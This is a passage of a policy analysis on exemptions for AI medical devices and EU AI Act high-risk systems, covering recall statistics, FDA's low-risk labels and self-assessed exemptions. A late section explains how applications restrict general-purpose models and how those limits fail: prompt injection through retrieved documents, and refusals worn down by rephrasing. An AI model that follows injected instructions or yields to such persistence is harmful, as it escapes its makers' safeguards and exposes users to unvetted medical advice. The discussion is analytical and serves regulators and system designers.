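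The labels that HHS relied on can also be wrong. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both involved the glucose monitor, and in both cases the person who reported the death did not attribute it to the device. Some events labeled as malfunctions were user errors, such as a reading from an expired test strip. Such labels overstate the harm from AI devices, but the reports also understate it because they omit missed diagnoses that nobody reports. HHS could not have corrected either error by counting labels.

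FDA's problem codes make AI faults hard to find even when someone reports them. The international coding system has 27 top-level categories of device problem, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes one that covers software in general, from ordinary programs to AI systems. In counts for April through August 2026 from openFDA, the agency's public data service, none of the 40 most common terms was specific to AI. The term "Computer Software Problem" appeared in 11,850 reports, and a term meaning that no appropriate code was available appeared in 15,295.

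A missed tumor would probably be filed under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", a term that was used in 156,996 reports in the same period and could equally describe a bad glucose reading. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* had to search for reports about AI by manufacturer and device name. Reports about one faulty general-purpose model would therefore be filed separately under the name of each product built on it.

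## Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an adverse-event report, because it usually means the maker has decided to act. The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized, and several research teams have matched that list against the agency's recall database.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports recalls for 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) checked in November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%) on the list through August 2024. The 47 additional devices in Lee's study can hardly account for 17 more with recalls, so the two teams probably matched devices to recalls differently.

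Both shares are below the 10.7% that Dubin and colleagues found for all 510(k) devices, but many AI devices have been on sale only briefly. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of AI devices are recalled within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. In Maisel's older data on all 510(k) clearances, the figures were 1.6% after one year and 8.5% after six. AI devices therefore seem to have their first recall sooner, but there is no sign that more of them are recalled in the long run.

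Lee and colleagues also counted each recall once for every device it covered, which gave 182 recall events, 79 of them (43.4%) within a year of clearance. That share exaggerates how early recalls come, because a device cleared in January 2024 could only have had a first-year recall by November 2024. The one-year estimate of 3.4% avoids this problem and is still about twice Maisel's figure. Better testing before sale might have found faults that surfaced so quickly, which gives some support to the premise that review can prevent harm.

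Almost all of these devices went through review. Ren's team used data that Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) compiled in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Of the 903 devices, 877 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through PMA. Only two were exempt, and neither was recalled. FDA compiles its list mainly from the summaries that accompany marketing authorizations, so AI products sold under an exemption would rarely appear on it.

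### Clinical evidence and recalls

Lee and colleagues sorted the devices by the clinical validation described in FDA's public summaries: none, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial, which collects new data as patients are treated. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pushed these companies to launch products quickly.

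A simpler explanation is that large publicly traded companies make many of the scanners and other machines on the list. The analysis did not separate machines from software, and machines are recalled far more often. In Ren and colleagues' data, 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware had a recall (12.1%), compared with 14 of the 664 software-only devices (2.1%). If scanner makers tend to submit bench tests instead of clinical studies, a lack of reported validation may partly indicate that the product is a machine.

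Ren and colleagues' unadjusted figures look similar to Lee's. Of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, 13 had a recall (2.6%), compared with 17 of the 218 documented as having no study (7.8%) and 13 of the 180 with no documentation either way (7.2%).

Most of this threefold gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, including hardware. For a typical radiology machine with AI software and no reported problems, they estimated a 3.69% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study (95% credible interval 1.15% to 12.67%) and 4.91% if it did not (1.63% to 16.81%). The paper's headline finding concerns only devices with no information in their documents about whether there was a study. These devices had 1.39 times the hazard of a recall, but the interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no effect. Ren and colleagues counted this as an increased risk because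 their rule required only an 80% probability that the hazard was higher.

The adjusted estimate may also be too low. With only 43 recalls and more than 30 variables, the researchers used a statistical method that pulls weak effects toward zero, which prevents many false findings but can shrink a real effect. They also adjusted for problems reported after release, which hides part of the benefit if clinical studies prevent recalls by exposing problems before sale. Some of the problem data came from European field safety notices, in which makers tell customers about corrective actions, so a notice may describe the same event as the recall it is used to predict.

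Raw recall rates can mislead when devices are compared by type of study. Windecker and colleagues' counts imply that only one of the 193 devices tested on existing data was recalled, compared with four of the 53 tested prospectively, including in randomized trials. Another 259 devices had a reported study whose design wasn't stated. The difference probably arises because makers run prospective studies for riskier or more complex products, and surely not because better trials cause recalls. The same problem affects comparisons of PMA with 510(k) devices.

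*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) describes a program that predicts recalls of AI devices. Its most influential feature was the number of patients in clinical trials. The paper presents this as independent support for Lee and colleagues' result, but the program was trained on their dataset.

Clinical evidence probably reduces recalls of AI devices somewhat, since both teams found a difference in the expected direction and there is a plausible reason for it. The data do not show how large the reduction is.

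### Testing FDA's low-risk labels

Ren and colleagues' data can also be used to test whether FDA can predict which AI devices will cause few problems. The agency runs two programs that reduce its oversight of selected device types. Neither is an exemption track, but FDA has to decide which types are suitable for each, much as it does when it grants exemptions.

The first program lets outside organizations that FDA has accredited carry out the initial review of a 510(k) submission. FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision. The program is for devices of low to moderate risk, according to FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program and Third Party Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* (2024). Class III types are never eligible, and FDA may also exclude types that:

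- use novel technology;
- require reviewers to assess complex clinical data;
- have had a Class I recall or another sign of a safety problem.

FDA removed duodenoscopes, for example, from the devices eligible for third-party review after linking infections to how hospitals cleaned them between patients. But most class I and II devices are eligible, according to FDA's *How to Submit a 510(k) Through the Third Party Review Program*, so eligibility is not very selective.

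The second program lets makers report malfunctions in quarterly summaries instead of one by one within 30 days. They must still report deaths and serious injuries individually. FDA explains in *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018) that it considered every product code for the program but generally left out those less than two years old, because it wanted prompt, detailed reports about them. *Unpacking Averages*, a blog series by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, quotes a 2022 draft in which FDA said it would also consider injuries, deaths and Class I or II recalls. The series calls the selection "frankly opaque" because FDA does not explain why it includes or excludes a particular code.

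The table below tests each label as an exemption rule for AI devices, along with two other features in the data for comparison. This assumes that the recalled devices were the ones that needed review, which is only roughly true.

| Feature that would earn exemption | Recall rate with the feature | Recall rate without it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for third-party review | 5.5% (24 of 437) | 4.1% (19 of 466) | 44% | 48% |
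| Eligible for summary malfunction reports | 6.7% (37 of 552) | 1.7% (6 of 351) | 14% | 60% |
| Reported clinical study | 2.6% (13 of 505) | 7.5% (30 of 398) | 70% | 57% |
| Software without hardware | 2.1% (14 of 664) | 12.1% (29 of 239) | 67% | 76% |

If a regulator exempted devices at random, sensitivity and specificity would add up to about 100%. They add up to 92% for third-party eligibility, a shortfall that could easily be chance, and to 74% for summary reporting, which is too low to be chance. An exemption for devices eligible for summary reporting would have covered 37 of the 43 recalled devices.

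This is a poor result for FDA's labels, but it does not mean that the agency's judgment is worse than chance. According to FDA's *Product Classification* database, the agency has made its newer AI codes ineligible for both programs. These include QIH for medical image processing, QFM for triage and QDQ for cancer detection. The older image-processing code LLZ, which falls under the same regulation as QIH, is eligible for summary reports, and so are fluoroscopic X-ray machines. The ineligible group therefore contains much of the recent standalone software, which has few recalls and has had less time to accumulate them, while machines are more common in the eligible group.

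Adjusting for hardware and time on sale reverses the result for third-party review. Devices ineligible for it then have 1.67 times the recall hazard of eligible ones (0.86 to 5.05), as one would expect if FDA keeps the riskier types for its own staff. Devices ineligible for summary reporting still have a lower hazard than eligible ones, at 0.48 times (0.13 to 1.09). Both intervals include 1, so neither result rules out there being no difference.

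Ren and colleagues think devices ineligible for summary reports may have fewer recalls because they face stricter evidence requirements. But the summary reporting program governs reports after sale and sets no requirements for evidence before sale. The explanation could still be partly right, because some of the ineligible AI codes, such as the triage code, require high accuracy. The analysis also did not account for what the software is meant to do, and software that sorts scans may simply be less likely to need a recall than software that controls a radiation beam.

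FDA uses past recalls to decide which device types are eligible, which creates another bias that should make the labels look better than they are. If the agency removes types with bad records from a program, the remaining types will have fewer recalls, so this bias cannot explain why the eligible AI devices had more.

The labels mostly reflect how familiar FDA is with a device type and how much detail it wants about malfunctions. Both are sensible considerations, but neither predicted which AI devices would be recalled. An AI regulator that based exemptions on an existing list of low-risk types could make the same mistake, even if the list worked well for the products it originally covered.

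The data can also be used to assess HHS's 2021 plan to exempt device types with few adverse-event reports. Of the 77 AI devices with an adverse-event report or a European safety notice, 21 had a recall (27%), compared with 22 of the 826 devices with neither (2.7%). Reports and notices are therefore informative about recalls, but about half of the devices with recalls had neither. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a higher proportion, with no adverse-event reports for 26 of the 40 AI devices that had recalls.

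### What went wrong in the recalled devices

Software design is the most common cause of AI device recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls among 878 AI devices that FDA authorized from 1997 to March 2024. Software design was the recorded cause of 68 recalls (42%), compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices. Another 13 were for other design faults, so design accounts for half of the AI recalls, compared with 22% of the others.

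Review may be more useful for AI products than for most devices because it can catch design faults. However, the makers had not yet established the cause of another 37 recalls (23%), and "software design" is a broad category that could cover anything from a wrong formula to a confusing screen. Reviewers had also cleared all of these devices despite their design faults.

Many of the recalls had nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues studied 691 devices, 40 of which had been recalled a total of 113 times. Some recalls were for low battery life, a cracked probe handle, scanner noise loud enough to damage hearing, or grease that left marks on head scans. They attributed 85 recalls (75.2%) to software, but these were mostly for ordinary programming faults, such as flipping images, losing scans, displaying another patient's scan or miscalculating a dose. Only one of the examples given for the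 40 devices clearly describes software that delayed diagnosis because it was not sensitive enough.

One device had 27 of the 113 recalls, and five devices together had more than half. A recall rate for "AI devices" therefore depends heavily on a few complex machines that happen to contain AI, and is weak evidence about products that are little more than a model.

Ren and colleagues examined problems reported by users and makers. For 31 devices, the reports included problems with how people used the device, including uses the maker had not expected, and 12 of these devices had a recall. Their adjusted hazard of recall was 3.33 times that of devices without such problems, though the interval (0.97 to 10.71) just includes no effect. If the pattern is real, it matters for any exemption that depends on intended purpose, because a regulator who reads only the stated purpose will not see how people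 use the product.

### One fault in every copy

Manufacturing and sterilization problems caused most of the recalls of exempt devices in Hall's small sample, but such problems have almost no equivalent in software. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* explains that a company can easily make thousands of copies of a program that work exactly like the original, but that getting the original right is difficult. Programs also do not wear out, and they may improve over time as makers find and remove faults.

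These differences strengthen the case for review. Testing one copy of a program in effect tests every copy, whereas a reviewer can learn little from one pacemaker about whether the factory will assemble the next one properly.

A software error can be more serious than a manufacturing error because it can affect every unit. If 1,000 hospitals each buy a machine, a factory error in one unit in 100 leaves ten hospitals with a faulty machine, while a software error affects all 1,000. Each case counts as one recall, so comparing recall rates can make software look safer than it is. In Lee and colleagues' data, the 109 recall events for errors in diagnosis or measurement covered 935,063 units, or about 8,600 each on average.

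The same AI program can be more accurate at one hospital than at another. Windecker and colleagues warn that accuracy can also fall over time as a hospital's patients or scanners change, even if the program itself does not. Public documents offer little help in predicting where accuracy will suffer. Of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, only 145 had results by sex and 117 by age group.

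Software faults are also harder to anticipate. A program follows different paths through its code depending on the input, so a fault on a rarely used path can stay hidden for years and then appear without warning. A small change in one place can cause a serious problem somewhere else. FDA traced 242 recalls from 1992 through 1998 to software failures, according to its 2002 guidance. In 192 of these (79%), a change made after the software's release had introduced the fault.

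If that were still true, review before sale would miss most software faults, because they would not yet exist when FDA reviewed the device. In Chen and colleagues' data, only 7 of the 75 software-related AI recalls were attributed to changes, but this figure is probably not comparable with FDA's. FDA asked when each fault had entered the software, whereas Chen and colleagues used the cause recorded for the recall, and a maker that introduces a design error in an update could reasonably call it a software design fault. Repeating FDA's analysis for AI devices would show how much review before sale could achieve, but nobody seems to have done it.

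### Few recalls, or quiet updates

The low recall rate of standalone AI software, 2.1%, could mean that the software is safe, that makers fix faults without a recall, or that nobody notices the faults.

The gap between software and machines exists partly because machines have physical parts, such as batteries and handles, that can break. But physical faults do not seem to explain most of it. In Lin and colleagues' list, 12 of the 40 devices had no recall for a software problem. Even if all 12 were machines, removing 12 from the 29 machines with recalls in Ren and colleagues' data would leave 17 of 239, or 7%, which is still more than three times the rate for standalone software. The calculation is rough because the two studies cover different periods, but it suggests that software inside machines has more recalls than software sold alone. Some of the machines deliver radiation or move patients,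 so a programming error can do immediate damage.

The legal definition of a recall leaves room for fixes that go unnoticed. According to Chen and colleagues, a correction counts as a recall only if FDA considers the product to be in violation of the law and would take legal action against it. An update that only improves a lawful product is not a recall. Suppose a company learns that its program misses too many small tumors, retrains the model and sends the new version to every hospital overnight. This is a recall if the old version was defective, but not if it was just less good than the new one, and the company makes that judgment first. Replacing a part in 1,000 scanners would be much harder to do unnoticed.

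Lee and colleagues list unlabeled software updates among the limitations of their study, and no one has counted them. The European notices hint at how many corrections the US recall figures omit. In Ren and colleagues' data, 41 AI devices had at least one field safety notice in Europe, but only 15 of these had a US recall. A study of US recalls would miss the problems that makers reported to European customers about the other 26. These are not necessarily hidden failures, since some notices concern minor matters such as labeling errors, and a company may sell a different version in Europe.

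Quick updates are often good for patients, and a regulator should not want companies to delay a fix to create a record. But official recalls of AI devices do not always end quickly. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events (59.3%) were still open when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall may mean only that paperwork is unfinished, but it can also mean that some customers are still using the faulty version.

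Unnoticed errors may be a bigger gap in the recall record than quiet updates. Users can easily spot a flipped image or another patient's scan, and recalls for such faults are common. A missed tumor is usually harder to notice, and recalls for poor accuracy are rare, probably because users don't see the errors rather than because the software doesn't make them. The recall record is reasonable evidence that standalone AI software seldom fails in obvious ways, but it provides little information about how often the software is wrong.

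## Self-assessed exemptions in the EU AI Act

When FDA considers exempting a type of device, it can at least look at recalls of devices already on sale. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a system (usually the company that develops and sells it) decides whether that system is exempt, and must do so before anyone has used it.

The exemption, in Article 6(3) of the Act, covers only systems that would otherwise be high-risk because Annex III lists their intended purpose. The listed uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product needing an outside safety assessment does not qualify, which probably rules out most radiology software.

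When a system is exempt, neither its provider nor its deployers (the organizations that use it) have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. A false exemption therefore usually means that nobody had to manage the system's risks, test its data for bias or arrange human oversight. It usually does not remove an outside review, because among the listed systems only biometric ones may currently need an outside assessor, and other providers check their own compliance.

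### The four conditions

A provider has to answer three questions:

1. Is the system's intended purpose on the Annex III list? If not, it needs no exemption.
2. Does the system meet at least one of four conditions, which describe minor roles in a decision?
3. Does the system profile people? If so, it is high-risk even if it meets a condition.

Under Article 6(3), an exempt system must also not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this does not require a separate assessment of risk. A system that meets one of the conditions may count as posing no significant risk even though "certain risks might remain".

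The Commission compensates by reading the conditions narrowly, because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the Act's requirement that an exempt system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The examples below follow the draft.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders, such as "travel itinerary" | Labeling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
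| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Showing officials where a completed eligibility check differs from earlier ones | Inferring criteria from earlier decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

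The third condition gives software the most influence. A school may use a system to flag grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern, and may then change a grade. But the teacher must have finished grading first, and a person must properly review the discrepancy, considering the evidence behind the original grade as well as the software's output.

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgment or prediction. The person profiled need not be the subject of the decision. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might meet the third condition, but it is high-risk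 because it profiles the recruiters.

All four conditions concern the task a system performs, not how well it does so. A document sorter that misfiles one page in 20 can qualify as easily as one that misfiles one in 2,000. Providers also don't have to consider whether users would notice a harmful error, which FDA considers when deciding whether to exempt a class II device type.

### Human involvement and combined systems

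According to the European Commission, a provider cannot claim an exemption on the ground that a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems must have human oversight anyway, so its presence does not show that a system is low-risk. A person's role matters only as evidence of the system's task, for example if it shows that the software only polishes work someone has already completed.

This rule is sensible because a caseworker with 200 files to close may accept whatever the system recommends. If a promise of human review were enough for an exemption, almost any provider could qualify by writing one into its instructions.

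The Commission also wants to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the draft treats them as one system, and each part loses any exemption it would have had by itself. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A procedural part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

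### A CV tool that sorts and one that ranks

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for 20 vacancies. One tool reads each application and puts it in the folder for the vacancy the applicant named. Another scores each applicant's suitability and ranks the applicants by score. Both tools have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers software that analyzes and filters job applications. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high-risk AI, a phrase that could describe either tool.

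The first tool, which sorts job applications by vacancy, probably qualifies for the exemption. The draft allows an exemption for a similar task, sorting school applications by the grade applied for, as long as the software does not evaluate the applicants. The tool handles personal data but draws no conclusions about anyone, so it does not profile applicants.

The ranking tool fails every condition. The Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, and a specific evaluation of an applicant is more than a preparatory task. The other two conditions require a person to have finished the work or the assessment first, but nobody has assessed these applicants yet. The tool also predicts how well people would do a job, which is profiling, so it would be high-risk even if it met a condition. It would still be high-risk if a recruiter checked the ranking.

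Many products lie between these two. Suppose a third tool sorts applicants into folders by years of experience. If applicants enter the number themselves, the tool only compares it with fixed limits. If the tool processes their CVs and classifies which jobs count as relevant experience, it is evaluating the applicants. But even the version that uses self-entered numbers determines who gets an interview if the recruiter opens only the folder for ten years or more. Careful lawyers could disagree about whether that version materially influences the outcome.

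A provider could also sell the ranking tool as two modules, one that extracts skills from CVs into a table and one that ranks the rows. The first task is a clear example of procedural work, because the Act's recitals mention turning unstructured data into structured data. Under the draft, however, the two modules form one high-risk system.

The case is harder if the employer buys only the extraction module and ranks the rows with a spreadsheet formula. The provider may not know about the ranking. According to the European Commission, an employer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A small employer might not realize that it had made such a change by using a spreadsheet.

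Even a simple sorting tool can do harm. If it misfiles 1% of the 2,000 applications, 20 people may lose their chance at a job without knowing why. If most of the misfiled CVs are in an unfamiliar foreign format, the errors mainly affect immigrants. The exemption frees the provider from the high-risk duty to examine its data for bias. Whether the exemption is a mistake depends on how often such errors occur, which is not part of the Article 6(3) test.

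### How a provider claims the exemption

The provider needs no permission and does not have to wait for an answer. (Parliament's 2023 version of the Act would have made providers notify an authority, which would have had three months to object.) Before sale, the provider must write an assessment. The European Commission expects it to describe:

- the system's intended purpose;
- why that purpose is on the high-risk list;
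- which condition the system meets, and why;
- why the system does not profile people.

The provider keeps this document and must produce it when an authority asks. It must also register the system in an EU database, so that authorities can trace exempt systems. The Commission encourages organizations to look up a system there before buying it.

In 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempt systems. Legislators kept registration but shortened the form. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed from it a short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of EU countries where the system is available. The provider still has to state the system's intended purpose and the condition it relies on for the exemption.

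In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but explain that they wanted to cut costs and make the requirements more proportionate. Dropping the summary can save very little, since the provider must write out its reasoning in the assessment anyway. Outsiders lose more. A rejected applicant who looks up a hiring tool can see that its provider claims a "narrow procedural task" but not why, and only an authority can demand the full assessment.

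Each country's market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, can evaluate a system it suspects is misclassified. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it can order the provider to comply and take corrective action. It can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules.

Since the July amendments, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed the model. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order the company to keep its data. So if a model developer sells its own CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would examine the claim to an exemption. If another company builds the tool on the same model, a national authority would normally examine the claim. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises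 can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months.

### A draft text and postponed duties

None of these provisions apply yet. The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the July amendments moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028. The amendments did not change the wording of the exemption.

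Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on countries that were slow to set up their authorities. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest are still in development.

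The guidelines are late too. The law gave the Commission until February 2, 2026, to issue them (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The draft appeared on May 19, and the Commission extended the consultation by a month to July 23. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026 (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026), but none had appeared by late November.

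Even the final version of the Commission's guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow them. A provider that departs from the guidelines would be wise to document a good argument for doing so.

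Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties without needing Article 6(3). The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under the recitals, selling one unit before the deadline also covers later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell its first CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

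This grace period gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns. Software changes often, so many products will probably lose the protection within a few years, though this depends largely on what counts as a significant change. For example, a company that replaces the model inside its tool might call this routine maintenance.

### How consistently people classify systems

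Self-assessment works only if people who read the rules honestly reach similar answers. The best-known survey of real systems suggests that many cases are unclear. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organization that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

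This survey is now only a rough guide. It predates the final wording of the four conditions and the Commission's examples, which should settle some of the unclear cases. It also measured how often one group of experts was unsure, not how often two groups would disagree. A company has to classify its systems rather than leave 40% of them undecided, and it has a financial reason to resolve its doubts in favor of exemption.

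The boundaries are difficult to define. The part of the Commission's draft guidelines on listed uses runs to almost 150 pages, much of it examples, but terms such as "materially influence", "genuinely separable" and "proper" human review still leave room for judgment. On the separate rules for AI in regulated products, the law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the draft's interpretation of one test as expansive and expects it to bring in substantially more systems.

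A direct test would be to give several lawyers the same system descriptions and compare their classifications. Raw agreement can look high, however, when most systems are exempt. Suppose two lawyers each classify 90 of 100 systems as exempt and 10 as high-risk, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Both label the same five systems high-risk, but each also labels five high-risk that the other exempts. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 systems. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

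Such a test could also show whether incentives affect the lawyers' judgments, if half of them advised the provider and half advised the authority. Language models could assess the same descriptions, since many companies will probably use them to draft their assessments. But if a model always agreed with the lawyers, that would show only that the rule is predictable. The tool that sorts applications by vacancy could still misfile immigrants' CVs even if everyone agreed that it was exempt.

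Nobody can yet check real exemption decisions against outcomes, because providers do not have to record those decisions until December 2027. Even then, the AI Act will require reports of serious incidents only for high-risk systems, so a wrongly exempted system will be missing from the records that might reveal the mistake. In the US, by contrast, makers of exempt devices must still report deaths and serious injuries to FDA.

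### The case for self-assessment, and against it

The strongest reason for an exemption is that the listed uses are broad. Without one, software that detects duplicate job applications would be subject to the same requirements as software that decides whom to interview. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, says compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 in costs for certain high-risk systems and attributes the estimate to the Commission. That could easily exceed a small company's profit on a duplicate detector.

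In the earlier hypothetical, a regulator had to review 100 type A applications to stop one harmful one. By Mills's figures, the high-risk duties would cost €2.4 million to €4.0 million for each harmful application stopped, even if they worked every time. That is a lot to spend on software that mostly files documents, though it is less than the $10 million estimated from the cost of a 510(k).

The exemption also avoids treating every system in a broad category alike. Because each provider assesses a specific system, a duplicate detector and a ranking tool can be classified differently even though both are used in recruitment. Requiring officials to approve each claim would be slow, particularly in countries that have only just set up an authority. The Commission can also correct the rule later by adding conditions or modifying the existing ones.

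The main objection to self-assessment is that providers judge their own systems and benefit from finding them exempt. A provider saves tens of thousands of euros if it concludes that its tool performs only a narrow procedural task, and its customers avoid the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, so neither has much reason to question a generous reading of the exemption. The provider also writes the statement of intended purpose on which it bases the assessment, and can easily reword it.

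Penalties could deter deliberate abuse with little enforcement. With a fine of €1 million and a 5% chance of getting caught, a provider would face an expected penalty of €50,000, which is more than the higher of Mills's cost figures. But the authority would have to show that the provider meant to circumvent the rules, which is difficult when 40% of cases are unclear. Penalties do even less to prevent honest mistakes, which leave the same people unprotected.

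Authorities therefore need to check some claims without waiting for a complaint. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that several European groups asked EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify what AI companies declare about themselves. Their letter concerns the most advanced models, but self-assessed exemptions also rely on companies' own declarations. Each year, an authority could request the assessments for a random sample of registered systems and test those systems. Even 100 such checks would give a first estimate of how often providers misclassify their systems, though they would miss unregistered systems.

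Colorado's AI law, as signed in 2024, had a similar exemption. It regulated AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions such as hiring and lending, but excluded systems meant for a narrow procedural task or for detecting patterns in past decisions. These exclusions used nearly the same words as the EU's first and third conditions. The law was stricter in having no general exemption for preparatory work or for improving completed work. But it created no public register of exempt systems, so wrong claims would have been harder to find. Legislators have since changed the law, so the 2024 text is useful as an example of such an exemption but doesn't show what companies in Colorado have to do now.

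## General-purpose models inside narrowly described applications

The exemptions in Colorado and the EU depend on a system's intended task, as its provider describes it. For most software, this description is a fair guide to what the product can do, because a programmer had to write each function. The maker of an application that wraps a general-purpose model instead starts with a model that can already do thousands of things and tries to restrict it to one.

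### How makers narrow a model

When a patient pastes a report into the tool that rewrites radiology reports, the firm's software puts hidden instructions before it to rewrite the report and decline other requests. The software may also search a glossary and add definitions of difficult terms, a technique called retrieval. It then sends all this text to the model, which runs on the developer's computers. A filter, sometimes a second and smaller model, blocks the answer if it looks like medical advice. Otherwise the interface shows the answer to the patient.

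None of these layers removes an ability from the model. The instructions are only text, and the model may follow what the patient typed instead. A retrieved document can also contain wording that the model treats as an instruction, which attackers exploit through prompt injection. Filters miss phrasings their designers didn't expect. The interface can be the firmest limit, because a patient who can only upload a report and press a button has no way to ask about a drug dose. But many makers will want a text box, since patients have follow-up questions.

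The general-purpose model that an application uses may have no regulatory status of its own. The FDA noted in a 2024 paper for its advisers that a generative product can send queries to a model that is not itself a medical device.

Even a model that usually declines prohibited requests will sometimes answer one if people keep asking. If it declines 95% of requests for medical advice, and each attempt is independent, a patient who asks in ten different ways has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of getting at least one answer. To show at 95% confidence that the model answers less than 1% of such requests, the firm would need to test it on about 300 of them and have it decline every one, and the test requests would have to resemble what real patients type.

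A maker can set tighter limits by giving the model less to do. In December 2025 FDA cleared UpDoc, a clinician-supervised product that uses a language model, through 510(k). According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that helps companies get medical AI cleared, the product has conversation on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside. (In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Perhaps UpDoc was not yet on sale, or the reporter did not count a product that works by fixed rules.)

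If regulators instead classified products by what the underlying model can do, they would include almost everything, because the same model might run the radiology tool, a recipe app and a tax helper, and any of the three could produce advice about chest pain. FDA does not take this approach. In a discussion paper of August 2026, which Innolitics quotes, the agency wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Intended purpose distinguishes these products reasonably well when users stick to it, but someone who has just read a frightening scan report is much more likely to ask about treatment than someone using a recipe app, however the two products are labeled.

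In its paper, the FDA named uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use as one of the risks, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

An application built on a general-purpose model could wrongly end up in a low-risk exemption track in at least four ways. Its maker could label it a wellness product or disclaim medical use, claim that it only supports a professional's decisions, divide one function among several products, or replace the underlying model after classifying the product.

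### Wellness labels and disclaimers

The 21st Century Cures Act excluded software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, if the software is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. In *General Wellness* (2026), FDA goes further and says it does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices or whether they comply with device rules, including those on registration, manufacturing and adverse-event reporting. This frees makers from more duties than an ordinary exemption does, and harm from a wellness app may not appear in MAUDE, FDA's database of adverse-event reports. FDA adds that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

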